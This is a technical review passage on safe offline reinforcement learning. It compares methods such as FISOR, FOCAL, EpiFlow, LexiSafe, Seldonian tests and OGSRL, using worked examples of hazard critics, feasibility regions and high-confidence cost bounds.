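Let $h(s)$ be a score for a single state that is positive if the state violates the constraint and zero or negative if it doesn't. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, define feasibility with a tool from control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The hazard of a state is the highest score that lies ahead under the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible:

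$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

The feasible region is the set of states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is $V_h^*(s)$ with the first action fixed to $a$, and the hazard critic is the learned version of $Q_h^*$.

Suppose a train moves 10 metres per step and can slow by at most 1 metre per step. It will travel at least $9 + 8 + \dots + 1 = 45$ metres before it stops. If the buffers are 44 metres away, $h$ is still negative but $V_h^*$ is already positive.

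A cost limit of zero would express the same goal, but it is hard to apply when costs are estimated. Expected total cost is never negative, so a safe state has a cost of exactly zero, and an estimate of even 0.01 makes it look unsafe. The hazard of a safe state can be clearly below zero, which leaves room for small errors. When Zheng and colleagues used a cost critic to find the feasible region instead, it classified far too many states as infeasible. On eight simulated robot tasks, the average return fell from 0.39 to −0.03, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. Two of the eight policies also exceeded the cost limit.

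Like ordinary values, hazards can be learned from single recorded steps. The feasible Bellman operator computes

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a') .$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes repeated updates converge, and the result approaches the true hazard as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can detect a violation. Zheng's and Keswani's methods both set $h = -1$ for a state without cost and $h = 25$ for a state with cost, so an unavoidable violation $k$ steps ahead gives a hazard of $26\gamma^k - 1$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive up to 324 steps ahead. If $h$ were 1 instead of 25 for a state with cost, the hazard would be positive only up to 68 steps ahead.

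### Learning hazards from recorded actions

The minimum over $a'$ includes actions that nobody took, whose hazards the critic may badly underestimate. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with expectile regression, which uses only recorded actions. It fits $V_h$ by minimising

$$\big|\omega - \mathbb 1(u>0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s),$$

where $\mathbb 1(u>0)$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For $\omega = 0.5$, the result is the average hazard of the recorded actions. For $\omega = 0.9$, actions with a hazard below $V_h$ count nine times as much as those above it, which pulls $V_h$ down. As $\omega$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the lowest hazard among the recorded actions.

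With $\omega = 0.9$, the result can still be far from the minimum. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a hazard of −1 and the other half have 25. The best fit satisfies $0.9\,(V_h + 1) = 0.1\,(25 - V_h)$, so $V_h = 1.6$ and the state counts as infeasible, although half the recorded actions are safe. A state with these two hazard values passes only if at most 26% of its recorded actions are unsafe. This error is cautious, but it makes the estimated region depend on how many of a state's recorded actions are unsafe, not just on whether a safe action exists there.

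Randomness causes the opposite error. The regression for $Q_h$ averages over the next states in the data, so an action that risks a violation only once, with probability $p$, has a hazard of about $25.7p - 1$. A 3% chance of a collision gives −0.23, so the action counts as safe. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, explain that this is hard to fix because each record contains only one next state, so the data don't identify the worst one that could have followed.

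### FISOR: imitation with two sets of weights

The method of Zheng and colleagues, FISOR, first learns the hazard and reward critics, neither of which depends on the policy. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward in feasible states and the lowest hazard elsewhere, while staying close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. The solution reweights the recorded actions, $\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with

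$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0,\\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 .\end{cases}$$

The advantage $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ measures how much an action's value exceeds the state's value, and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ is the equivalent for hazard. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how far the policy departs from the data.

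For example, suppose drivers in a feasible state braked 50% of the time, overtook 30% of the time and cut across traffic 20% of the time, with reward advantages of 0, 1 and 3. If the critic correctly classifies cutting across as unsafe, that action gets zero weight. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the policy then brakes 38% of the time and overtakes 62% of the time. If the critic instead estimates the hazard of cutting across as −0.1, the policy cuts across 75% of the time. The rule uses only the sign of the estimated hazard, so a tiny error that changes the sign has the same effect as a huge one.

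FISOR fits these reweighted actions with a diffusion model. It acts by drawing 16 candidate actions from the model and taking the one with the lowest hazard.

Removing either the rule for infeasible states or the diffusion model raised the average cost above the safety limit. On six tasks with a simulated car, the full method had an average normalised cost of 0.53, where 1 is the limit. The cost rose to 4.1 when the policy learned nothing from infeasible states, so the policies evidently entered such states and had to learn how to leave them. With a normal distribution in place of the diffusion model, the cost was 2.3. A normal distribution has only one peak, so if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the peak falls on the obstacle.

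FISOR's formulation allows no violations, but a normalised cost of 0.53 is about five units of cost per episode on these tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety in all tasks, but their experiments showed only that the average cost was below a limit of 10, or 5 on easier tasks.

### FOCAL: one critic for each record

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps the division into two regions but extracts the policy differently. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a recorded action into a short random code and a decoder turns a state and a code back into an action. To act, the policy draws a code and runs the decoder once, whereas a diffusion model needs many passes. A thousand steps of a simulated walking task took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR.

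Before each update, FOCAL sorts the records by the signs of the two hazard estimates:

| | Action looks safe ($\hat Q_h \le 0$) | Action looks unsafe ($\hat Q_h > 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| State looks feasible ($\hat V_h \le 0$) | raise reward | ignore |
| State looks infeasible ($\hat V_h > 0$) | ignore | lower hazard |

The policy then minimises a different loss for each of the two groups it uses:

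$$\text{feasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r \hat Q_r(s,\hat a), \qquad \text{infeasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h \hat Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action and $\hat a$ is the decoder's version of it. The first term keeps the two close, and the second moves $\hat a$ towards more reward or less hazard. Another term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that codes drawn from that distribution later produce sensible actions. Each record uses only one critic, so the method doesn't need a weight to balance reward against safety, such as a Lagrange multiplier.

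Setting the derivative of the feasible loss to zero gives the action that training aims for:

$$\hat a^* = a + \tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\nabla \hat Q_r(s,\hat a^*) .$$

The distance from the recorded action is therefore at most half of $\lambda_r$ times the critic's steepest slope. FOCAL sets $\lambda_r$ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the reward estimates. If that average is 50 and the slope is at most 10, the distance is at most 0.25.

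The feasible loss contains no hazard term, so only this distance limits the rise in hazard. If the hazard critic's slope is at most 8, the hazard can rise by up to 2, for example from −1 to 1. The training target could then be an action that the hazard critic rates as unsafe. Keswani and colleagues prove the general version of this bound and note that it doesn't apply to the actions the policy takes once it is running.

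FOCAL's stated reason for ignoring safe-looking actions in infeasible-looking states is that the two estimates contradict each other, probably because of approximation error. But expectile regression can produce this combination without any such error. In the earlier example, $V_h$ was 1.6 and half the actions had a hazard of −1. FOCAL would ignore these safe actions and train only on the unsafe ones, adjusted to be somewhat less hazardous. FISOR's weights would instead strongly favour the safe actions. In a test on AntVelocity, a task with a four-legged robot, fewer than 5% of records had the contradiction, and using them made little difference to return or cost. The effect could be larger in datasets that mix good and bad behaviour in the same states.

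### Choosing an action

FOCAL also uses the hazard estimates each time it acts:

1. It sets a scale $\sigma_z(s)$ equal to $-\hat V_h(s)$, but at least 0.1 and at most 1.
2. It draws 16 codes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_z(s)$, and decodes them into candidate actions.
3. It discards the candidates with a positive hazard estimate and takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest.
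4. If no candidate remains, it takes the one with the lowest hazard.

The scale is meant to make the policy more conventional near the boundary, since codes close to zero give typical actions. However, $h$ takes only the values −1 and 25, so the exact hazard of a state is also either −1 or 25. Values in between must come from discounting, from averaging over actions and outcomes, or from approximation error. They were common in practice, with the scale strictly between its limits in 50% of the states a simulated hopping robot visited and 39% of those a drone visited. So the scale probably reflects mixed evidence about a state as much as its distance from a violation.

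Keswani and colleagues compared the variable scale with fixed scales of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on four tasks. On two of them, every version had zero cost. The other two gave these normalised costs:

| Task | Scale 1 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 0.1 | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

The variable scale did best, but smaller fixed scales did not reliably reduce cost, and on DroneRun they increased it. The idea that typical actions are safer therefore does not fully explain the results. The fixed scales also differ less than they appear to, because the implementation cuts off each number in the code at ±0.5, which affects 62% of the numbers drawn with a scale of 1.

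The tests showed no sign of the optimizer's curse as the number of candidates grew, although choosing the highest reward among candidates that pass a noisy test can lead to it. On the hopping task, going from one candidate to 16 raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83 and reduced the normalised cost from 0.40 to 0. On four other tasks, 64 candidates never gave a higher cost than one. The candidates all come from a policy trained to stay close to the data, which probably limits how wrong the critic can be about them.

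### How critic errors reach the policy

The main theoretical argument for FOCAL concerns its sensitivity to errors. Many methods extract a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which imitates each recorded action with weight $\exp(\hat A/\tau)$. A small temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the actions with the highest estimated advantage $\hat A$. FISOR's weights have the same exponential form.

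Suppose the estimated advantage is the true one plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error multiplies the weight by $X = e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$, and the standard formula for the average of an exponential of a normal variable gives

$$\mathbb E[X] = e^{\sigma^2/(2\tau^2)}, \qquad \mathbb E[X^2] = e^{2\sigma^2/\tau^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}[X]}{\mathbb E[X]^2} = e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2} - 1 .$$

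FOCAL follows the slope of the critic instead. Let $\varepsilon(s,\hat a)$ be the critic's error for an action and $u(\hat a)$ the direction in which the network's parameters must change to make that action more likely. The error in the update is $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon(s,\hat a)\,u(\hat a)]$. Since $u$ averages to zero, an error that is the same for every action cancels out. For the rest, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

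$$\text{variance of the update} \;\le\; \lambda^2\, F\; \mathbb E\big[\sigma^2(s,\hat a)\big],$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the distribution of actions responds to the parameters. The next table assumes that errors in the critic grow in step with errors in the advantage.

| Advantage error $\sigma$ | Average weight, relative to no error | Relative variance of the weight | FOCAL's bound, relative to $\sigma = \tau$ |
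|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\tau$ | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| $\tau$ | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| $2\tau$ | 7.4 | 54 | 4 |
| $3\tau$ | 90 | 8,102 | 9 |

The second column shows a further problem with exponential weights. Even when the errors are unbiased, actions with more uncertain values get more weight on average, whereas pessimism would give them less. If two actions have the same true advantage, one with an error of $2\tau$ gets 4.5 times the average weight of one with an error of $\tau$.

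This comparison assumes unclipped weights, but practical implementations cap them. A cap prevents the variance from growing exponentially, but Keswani and colleagues point out that all actions at the cap then get the same weight, whatever their advantages. The comparison also sets an exact variance against an upper bound with an unknown constant, so it shows how the two grow but not which is smaller for a given error.

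The theorem also applies to a smoothed version of FOCAL, in which the decoder adds random noise to each action, and the bound grows without limit as this noise shrinks. The training loss contains no such noise, so the update depends directly on the critic's slope, which can be very wrong even when the critic's value errors are small. For instance, an error of $0.1\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 10.

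Finally, the variance measures differences between training runs. If every run underestimates the hazard of swerving because nobody in the data swerved, the variance is small even though the update is wrong. Advantage-weighted regression is less vulnerable to this error because it only imitates recorded actions, whereas a faulty critic can lead FOCAL to choose other actions.

Keswani and colleagues also compared the two versions in practice, using capped weights and leaving the rest of FOCAL unchanged. On two tasks with three training runs each, the cost of the version with exponential weights varied more and exceeded the limit at several points during training, while the cost of the version that follows the slope stayed below the limit. This test is more relevant than the theorem to the methods people use, but it is small.

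### How often does the critic misjudge the boundary?

All these rules treat the estimated boundary as if it were known. Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption by running their trained policies and comparing the critic's prediction for each action with what followed. They counted a step as unsafe if it or any later step in the episode violated the constraint.

| Task | Unsafe steps judged feasible | Safe steps judged infeasible | Steps judged feasible that were safe |
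|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |

These three percentages imply that about 13% of steps were unsafe on DroneRun, 26% on AntCircle and 16% on CarCircle. The CarCircle figure is surprising because the paper's main results show zero cost on that task, so the test presumably used different episodes or a different policy. Two other tasks had no violations, and the critic judged 9% and 20% of their safe steps infeasible.

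Some of the unsafe steps in the first column come from later mistakes by the policy, not errors by the critic. An action is feasible if some policy could stay safe after taking it, so the critic can correctly judge an action feasible even when the tested policy goes on to commit a violation. The critic's own error rate could therefore be lower than 12.5–25.7%, but the combined figure is the relevant one for a user.

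The second column shows how often the errors made FOCAL ignore reward. FOCAL takes an action with a positive hazard estimate only if all 16 candidates have one, so on these tasks it ignored reward in 22–32% of the steps that turned out to be safe.

FOCAL's only direct protection against errors in the hazard critic is to use the higher of two estimates, which doesn't help when both estimates have the same error. Keswani and colleagues propose, as future work, adding uncertainty estimates to the hazard critic and penalizing actions that the data cover poorly. One way to use such estimates could be to test the upper end of an uncertainty interval. If an action's hazard is −0.3 ± 0.4, the point estimate passes, but the upper end of 0.1 does not. This test would reject more unsafe actions but also more safe ones, and FOCAL already rejects many safe actions.

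### Less data and fewer violations

The critic must be trained on records from both sides of the boundary. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL and FISOR on random subsets of the trajectories for four tasks. With a quarter of the data, both stayed under the cost limit on all four. FOCAL's return fell by 0.05 to 0.08 on three tasks and was almost unchanged on the fourth, where its normalised cost rose from 0 to 0.53. FISOR's highest cost was 0.67. A random quarter contains the same mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour as the full data, so these runs test the amount of data more than its coverage.

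A second experiment kept only the lowest-cost 20% of trajectories for three tasks with a speed limit. FOCAL had zero cost on all three. Its return dropped from 0.81 to 0.46 on one and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, but hardly changed on the third. The trajectories it kept had an average cost of 10 to 19 per episode, at or above the limit of 10, so the critic's training data still contained many violations. A stricter selection was impractical because under 3% of all trajectories had zero cost.

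If the data contained no violations, every recorded state would have $h = -1$, and a critic that outputs −1 everywhere would fit the data perfectly. FOCAL would then treat all states as feasible and pass every candidate, and only the term that keeps actions close to the data would still restrain it. Data from a hospital or a factory could plausibly contain no violations, because people there avoid them as dangerous.

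### A return target for each state

FISOR and FOCAL learn reward and hazard separately and use the hazard to decide which one counts. Their reward critics can therefore promise a return that is available only by breaking the constraint later. EpiFlow, the method of Tayal and colleagues, instead asks how much return is still compatible with safety. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative in a violation, and let $z$ be a target for the return. The method learns

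$$\hat V(x,z) = \max_\pi \min\Big\{\, \text{return} - z,\ \min_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k \ell(x_k) \Big\}.$$

This quantity is zero or more only if a single policy reaches the target and never violates the constraint. The highest target that meets this condition, $z^*(x)$, is the best safe return from state $x$. If a slow route earns 70 without a violation and a fast route earns 90 but ends in a collision, then $z^* = 70$.

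After each step, the remaining target becomes $z' = (z - r)/\gamma$, and the values satisfy

$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \gamma \max_a \hat V(x',z')\big\} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 per step, a target of 10 stays constant, but a target of 11 keeps growing because the policy falls further short of it.

A function that ignores $z$ and measures only safety also satisfies the recursion, and networks trained with it tended to learn that function. Tayal and colleagues therefore add a penalty when $\hat V(x,z)$ exceeds either the best possible safety value or $V_r(x) - z$, where $V_r$ is the best return when safety is ignored. In the example, the penalty directly rules out targets above 90. For a target of 80, the slow route falls behind until the remaining target is out of reach. The penalty makes the value negative there, and the recursion passes that negative value back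 to the start. In plots for a simulated boat, the learned values barely changed with $z$ without the penalty but clearly changed with it.

The policy maximises the learned value at the target $z^*(x)$, while a penalty keeps it close to the data. This removes the abrupt switch between reward and hazard, but the boundary is still sensitive to errors in $\hat V$. Because of the discount, the safety margin of a policy that stays safe forever shrinks to zero, so the exact $\hat V$ is never positive. A feasible target has a value of exactly zero, which resembles the problem that Zheng and colleagues found with cost critics. If the collision on the fast route comes after 100 steps with $\ell = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted margin is −0.37. Overestimating $\hat V$ by 0.37 would raise the target from 70 to about 90, directing the policy towards the return of the unsafe route.

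Tayal and colleagues report small remaining costs on three tasks and attribute them to this kind of error, saying that targets are slightly too high where data near the boundary are sparse. They assume deterministic dynamics and describe their safety results as empirical, not formally verified.

### Separating the objectives in time

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates safety from reward by training phase rather than by state. The first phase uses weighted imitation to train a policy to minimise expected cost. The second phase continues training the same network for reward, with a penalty on cost to preserve what it learned in the first. (Some of the printed formulas have the wrong sign, evidently by mistake, and would favour costly actions.) The constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost.

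The order is less strict than the name, short for "lexicographic", suggests. The published algorithm for a single cost runs both phases within every training step, so the result is close to a weighted compromise between the two objectives. The weight on cost is a Lagrange multiplier. To adjust it, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the cost from a random batch of the dataset. This estimate reflects the recorded behaviour rather than the new policy, so if the recorded cost is above the limit, the weight keeps rising even when the new policy is safe.

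The theory also does not bound the final policy's cost, which the second phase may have increased. One theorem bounds the cost of the policy after the first phase, and another bounds the lost reward of the final policy. The number of records required grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ and with the size of the network. For $\gamma = 0.995$, a permitted error of 1, a cost of at most 1 per step and a network with three layers and 20,000 parameters, this is on the order of $10^{14}$ records, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks.

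The approach is more distinctive when there are several costs that differ in importance. In a driving simulator, a version with separate phases first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs under their limits. It also worked when it reduced speeding before crashes. Subtracting a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward failed to meet the limits at any of the crash weights tested, from 10 to 5,000. The comparison used only one driving environment. It also kept the weights fixed throughout training, so it doesn't show whether adjusting them would have worked as well.

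## Can a policy's safety be guaranteed with a stated probability?

FISOR, FOCAL and most other practical methods return a policy without a probability that it meets the cost limit. A separate test can supply that probability, whichever method produced the policy. The test uses records held out from training to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the policy's expected cost, and accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the existing policy stays in use. The uncertainty region in such a test is an interval for one number, the expected cost.

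### One candidate and one test

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general framework for such tests. They called algorithms that satisfy it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, such as expected cost minus the limit. If $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns for dataset $D$, the requirement is

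$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The only random quantity here is the dataset, so this is a requirement on the algorithm, not on any single policy. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two sets, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Use $D_1$ to choose one candidate with a high estimated reward that also seems likely to pass the test. This step may use the form of the test, but not the records in $D_2$.
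3. Use $D_2$ to compute a high-confidence upper bound on $g$ for the candidate, and return the candidate if the bound is zero or less.
4. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The fourth outcome never counts as a failure, because the algorithm has not recommended anything, but it doesn't show that the existing policy is safe.

The records in $D_2$ come from the existing policy $\pi_b$, so the test has to reweight them. With importance sampling, the estimated cost of candidate $\pi$ from $n$ episodes with costs $C_i$ is

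$$\hat C = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

If no weighted cost $w_iC_i$ can exceed $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound $\hat C + b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

Suppose each episode has one decision, to overtake or to wait, and collisions are allowed in at most 10% of episodes. The existing policy overtakes 20% of the time, and the candidate would overtake 50%. The test set has 1,000 episodes.

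| | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 200 | 800 |
| Collisions | 16 | 16 |
| Weight | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |

The estimated cost is $(16 \times 2.5 + 16 \times 0.625)/1000 = 0.05$, half the limit of 0.1. For $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.097, so the upper bound is 0.147 and the candidate fails. With the same collision rates, the candidate would need about 3,750 episodes to pass.

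A bound based on Student's t-test uses the measured spread of the weighted costs instead of their largest possible value. Its margin is only 0.017, so the candidate would pass with an upper bound of 0.067. But the t-test is exact only for normally distributed data, and these weighted costs are mostly zeros with a few large values. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind.

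Long episodes make the margin much wider. With ten such decisions in an episode, a weight can reach $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 episodes is then 369. The cost can only be 0 or 1, so a margin this wide gives no useful bound.

Actions that the existing policy never takes cause a different problem. Suppose a candidate swerves half the time and waits otherwise, but nobody in the data swerved. The weighted average includes only the episodes with waiting, so it puts the collision rate at 1% however dangerous swerving is. A safer test estimates the share of episodes without a collision and counts every swerve as a collision. That share is 49%, so the collision rate could be as high as 51%.

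Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated insulin doses before meals, and $g$ measured the increase in low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The paper's supplement describes this algorithm as quasi-Seldonian, which means it has no exact guarantee, so the evidence for its safety here comes from the simulated trials.

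### Why the test data can't be reused freely

The 5% applies to a single candidate chosen without the test data. If an algorithm tests 20 unsafe candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing, and returns one that does, the optimizer's curse applies again. If the errors are independent, the algorithm has a 64% chance of returning an unsafe policy.

If the 20 candidates are fixed in advance, testing each at $\delta/20$ restores the guarantee. In the overtaking example, this increases the margin from 0.097 to 0.137. The correction doesn't work for an optimiser that uses the test data to adjust a neural network, because the optimiser can fit the policy to the errors in those records. The same problem arises when a developer studies why a policy failed, retrains it and repeats the test on the same data, so the retrained policy needs new test records.

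Even a correct test doesn't ensure that 95% of accepted policies are safe. Suppose 90 of 100 projects propose an unsafe policy, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The other ten propose a safe policy, and each has a 50% chance of passing. On average, 4.5 unsafe and 5 safe policies pass, so nearly half of the accepted policies are unsafe.

### No worse than the existing policy on any objective

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires a new policy to be at least as good as the existing one on each of $d$ objectives, within a small tolerance. It treats costs as negative rewards and proposes two algorithms, both of which require the existing policy to be known.

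The first, H-OPT, uses importance-weighted estimates and gives each objective's bound a failure probability of $\delta/d$, so that all the bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$. As printed, its optimisation problem applies the test-set bound to every policy in the search, which would reuse the test data in the way just described. The stated guarantee holds only if the search uses the training set alone and is followed by a single test.

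The second algorithm, S-OPT, has no separate test. It starts from an uncertainty region of models around the estimated one, with an error bound $e(s,a)$ for each state and action, and limits how far the policy may depart from the existing one:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon .$$

If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the error bounds are 0.1 for braking, 0.4 for overtaking and 1.9 for swerving, the policy can move up to 20% of its probability from braking to overtaking, but only 5% from braking to swerving. S-OPT also requires that no objective gets worse in any state according to the estimated model. The true loss on each objective is then at most $\epsilon\, v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value.

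This bound is very loose. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the smallest $\epsilon$ in the main experiments, it allows a loss of $v_{\max}$. For the same $\gamma$ and $\epsilon \geq 0.02$, it allows any possible loss, because the values of two policies can't differ by more than $2v_{\max}$.

The algorithms did better in practice than the bound would suggest. Satija and colleagues tested them on 100 random grids with pits, using 10 to 2,000 recorded trajectories and $\delta = 0.1$. On average over several settings, both algorithms returned a policy worse than the existing one in under 10% of runs. Maximising a weighted sum of the objectives often failed, however much data there was. H-OPT used a t-test in these tests, so it was quasi-Seldonian by Thomas and colleagues' definition.

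Like WSAC's guarantee, this one is relative to another policy and doesn't enforce a fixed cost limit. Satija and colleagues note that their bounds can be adapted to such a limit, in which case the method returns "no solution found" when the data can't establish that a policy meets it.

Another test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the other was to avoid treatments that were rare in the data. An algorithm that maximised survival alone had an estimated survival score of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians, but it used rare treatments about twice as much. A score of 97.7 would mean that almost nobody died, which suggests the estimate was far too optimistic. S-OPT scored 66.1 and used slightly fewer rare treatments than the clinicians did.

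H-OPT scored 65.95 in all ten runs, the same score the paper gives for the clinicians, so it probably kept their policy. When both objectives had equal weight, H-OPT returned a policy whose estimates beat the clinicians' on both, with 86.4 for survival and far fewer rare treatments. That policy would also have been acceptable to a user who cared only about survival. A test can therefore fail because the algorithm proposed the wrong candidate, even when the data could support a better one.

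### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply a statistical test to the data instead of the policy. Their method assumes that people can compare the safety of two short clips and can sometimes judge whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget. It has four steps:

1. Train a value function on the comparisons, so that the states in safer clips get higher values.
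2. Score each recorded trajectory by the average value of its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random, label each as over or within the budget, and use the labels to choose a minimum score.
4. Train a policy to imitate the trajectories above that score.

The method scores whole trajectories because safe behaviour often depends on a sequence of actions. Suppose 20% of drivers are always careful and the rest act safely at each step with probability 0.7. At any one step, 76% of the recorded actions are safe. A policy that acts safely at that rate gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 0.4% of the time, whereas imitating only the fully safe trajectories gives a safe policy. Giving more weight to individual safe actions also helps in this example, but the weight has to grow with the length of the episode.

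The third step tests many thresholds on the same 200 labels without dividing $\delta$ among the tests. It starts with the top 15% of scores, then tries larger selections, up to the top 70%. A selection passes if the labels rule out an unsafe share above $\alpha$ at level $\delta$. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the last selection that passed. It can return a selection with an unsafe share above $\alpha$ only if the first such selection in the sequence passed, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This bound holds because the scores and the order of the tests are fixed before the labels are drawn.

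Haroon and Fleming use $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The top 15% contains about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories, and the first test passes only if at most four of them are over budget. If five are, the procedure issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious but uncertified selection.

The certificate concerns only how many of the selected trajectories are unsafe, and does not limit the policy's cost. The procedure bounds the probability of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. In repeated draws of the labels, this probability never exceeded 7.8%, within the permitted 10%. As with accepted policies, the share of issued certificates that are wrong can be much higher. On the Ant task, the procedure issued a certificate in under 1% of draws, and every one was wrong. Dividing $\delta$ by the probability of issuing a certificate gives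 an upper bound on this share. The bound is about 15% for PointGoal1, but about 50% for HalfCheetah, which gets a certificate in only a fifth of draws.

The policies' average cost was within budget on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, but the procedure had certified the data for only four of those 12. Mostly safe data also did not guarantee a safe policy. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the permitted 25%, although the procedure had not certified the selection. The policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even imitating only trajectories known to be within budget led to an average cost of 37 on Swimmer and exceeded the budget on two other tasks.

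Certifying the policy itself requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran their policies in the simulators, and on ten of the 15 tasks a high-confidence bound on expected cost was within budget in every training run. A hospital would have to run the policy on patients to get such a certificate. The data certificate is available before any policy exists, and other algorithms can use the same selected data. A transformer-based method exceeded the budget on two of the four certified tasks when trained on the full data, but stayed within it in all 36 runs on certified selections. All the comparisons and labels in these experiments came from the benchmarks' exact costs, so the approach has yet to be tested with human judgements.

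### Staying where the data support the model

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents OGSRL, a method for medical treatment that gives a probabilistic safety guarantee for a policy trained in a learned model. OGSRL's region is a set of states and actions that the data support. This is not an uncertainty region. It also differs from the feasible region, because a state can be common in the data and still be dangerous.

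A classifier called the guardian learns this region by fitting the smallest set of a certain shape that contains all but a chosen share of the records. OGSRL then maximises reward in the learned model while limiting the ordinary safety costs and the expected number of steps per episode that the policy spends outside the region. If that expected number is 0.05, the probability that the policy leaves the region during an episode is at most 5%. The check that the policy stays inside also uses the learned model, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for extending it to the real environment is heuristic.

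To allow for model errors, OGSRL replaces each cost limit $\bar c$ with $\bar c - \bar\varepsilon$. The margin must satisfy

$$\bar\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H .$$

The three terms cover the optimiser's error in meeting the limit, the error in the learned transitions, and what may happen after step $H$, when the policy may have left the region. If $\beta$ is the permitted probability of leaving it earlier, then under the finite-sample theorem the policy meets the original limits with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, which is 94% for $\beta = \delta = 0.01$. The theorem also bounds the loss in reward by $2\varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_H$ plus the loss within the learned model.

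The required margin can be far larger than the limit. For costs of at most 1 per step,

$$\varepsilon_H = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

This is about 8,200 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 20$, the length of the patient records in the experiments. The highest possible total cost is 100. Reducing the 8,200 to 1 takes more than 900 steps inside the region.

The transition error is proportional to

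$$h^\zeta + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}},$$

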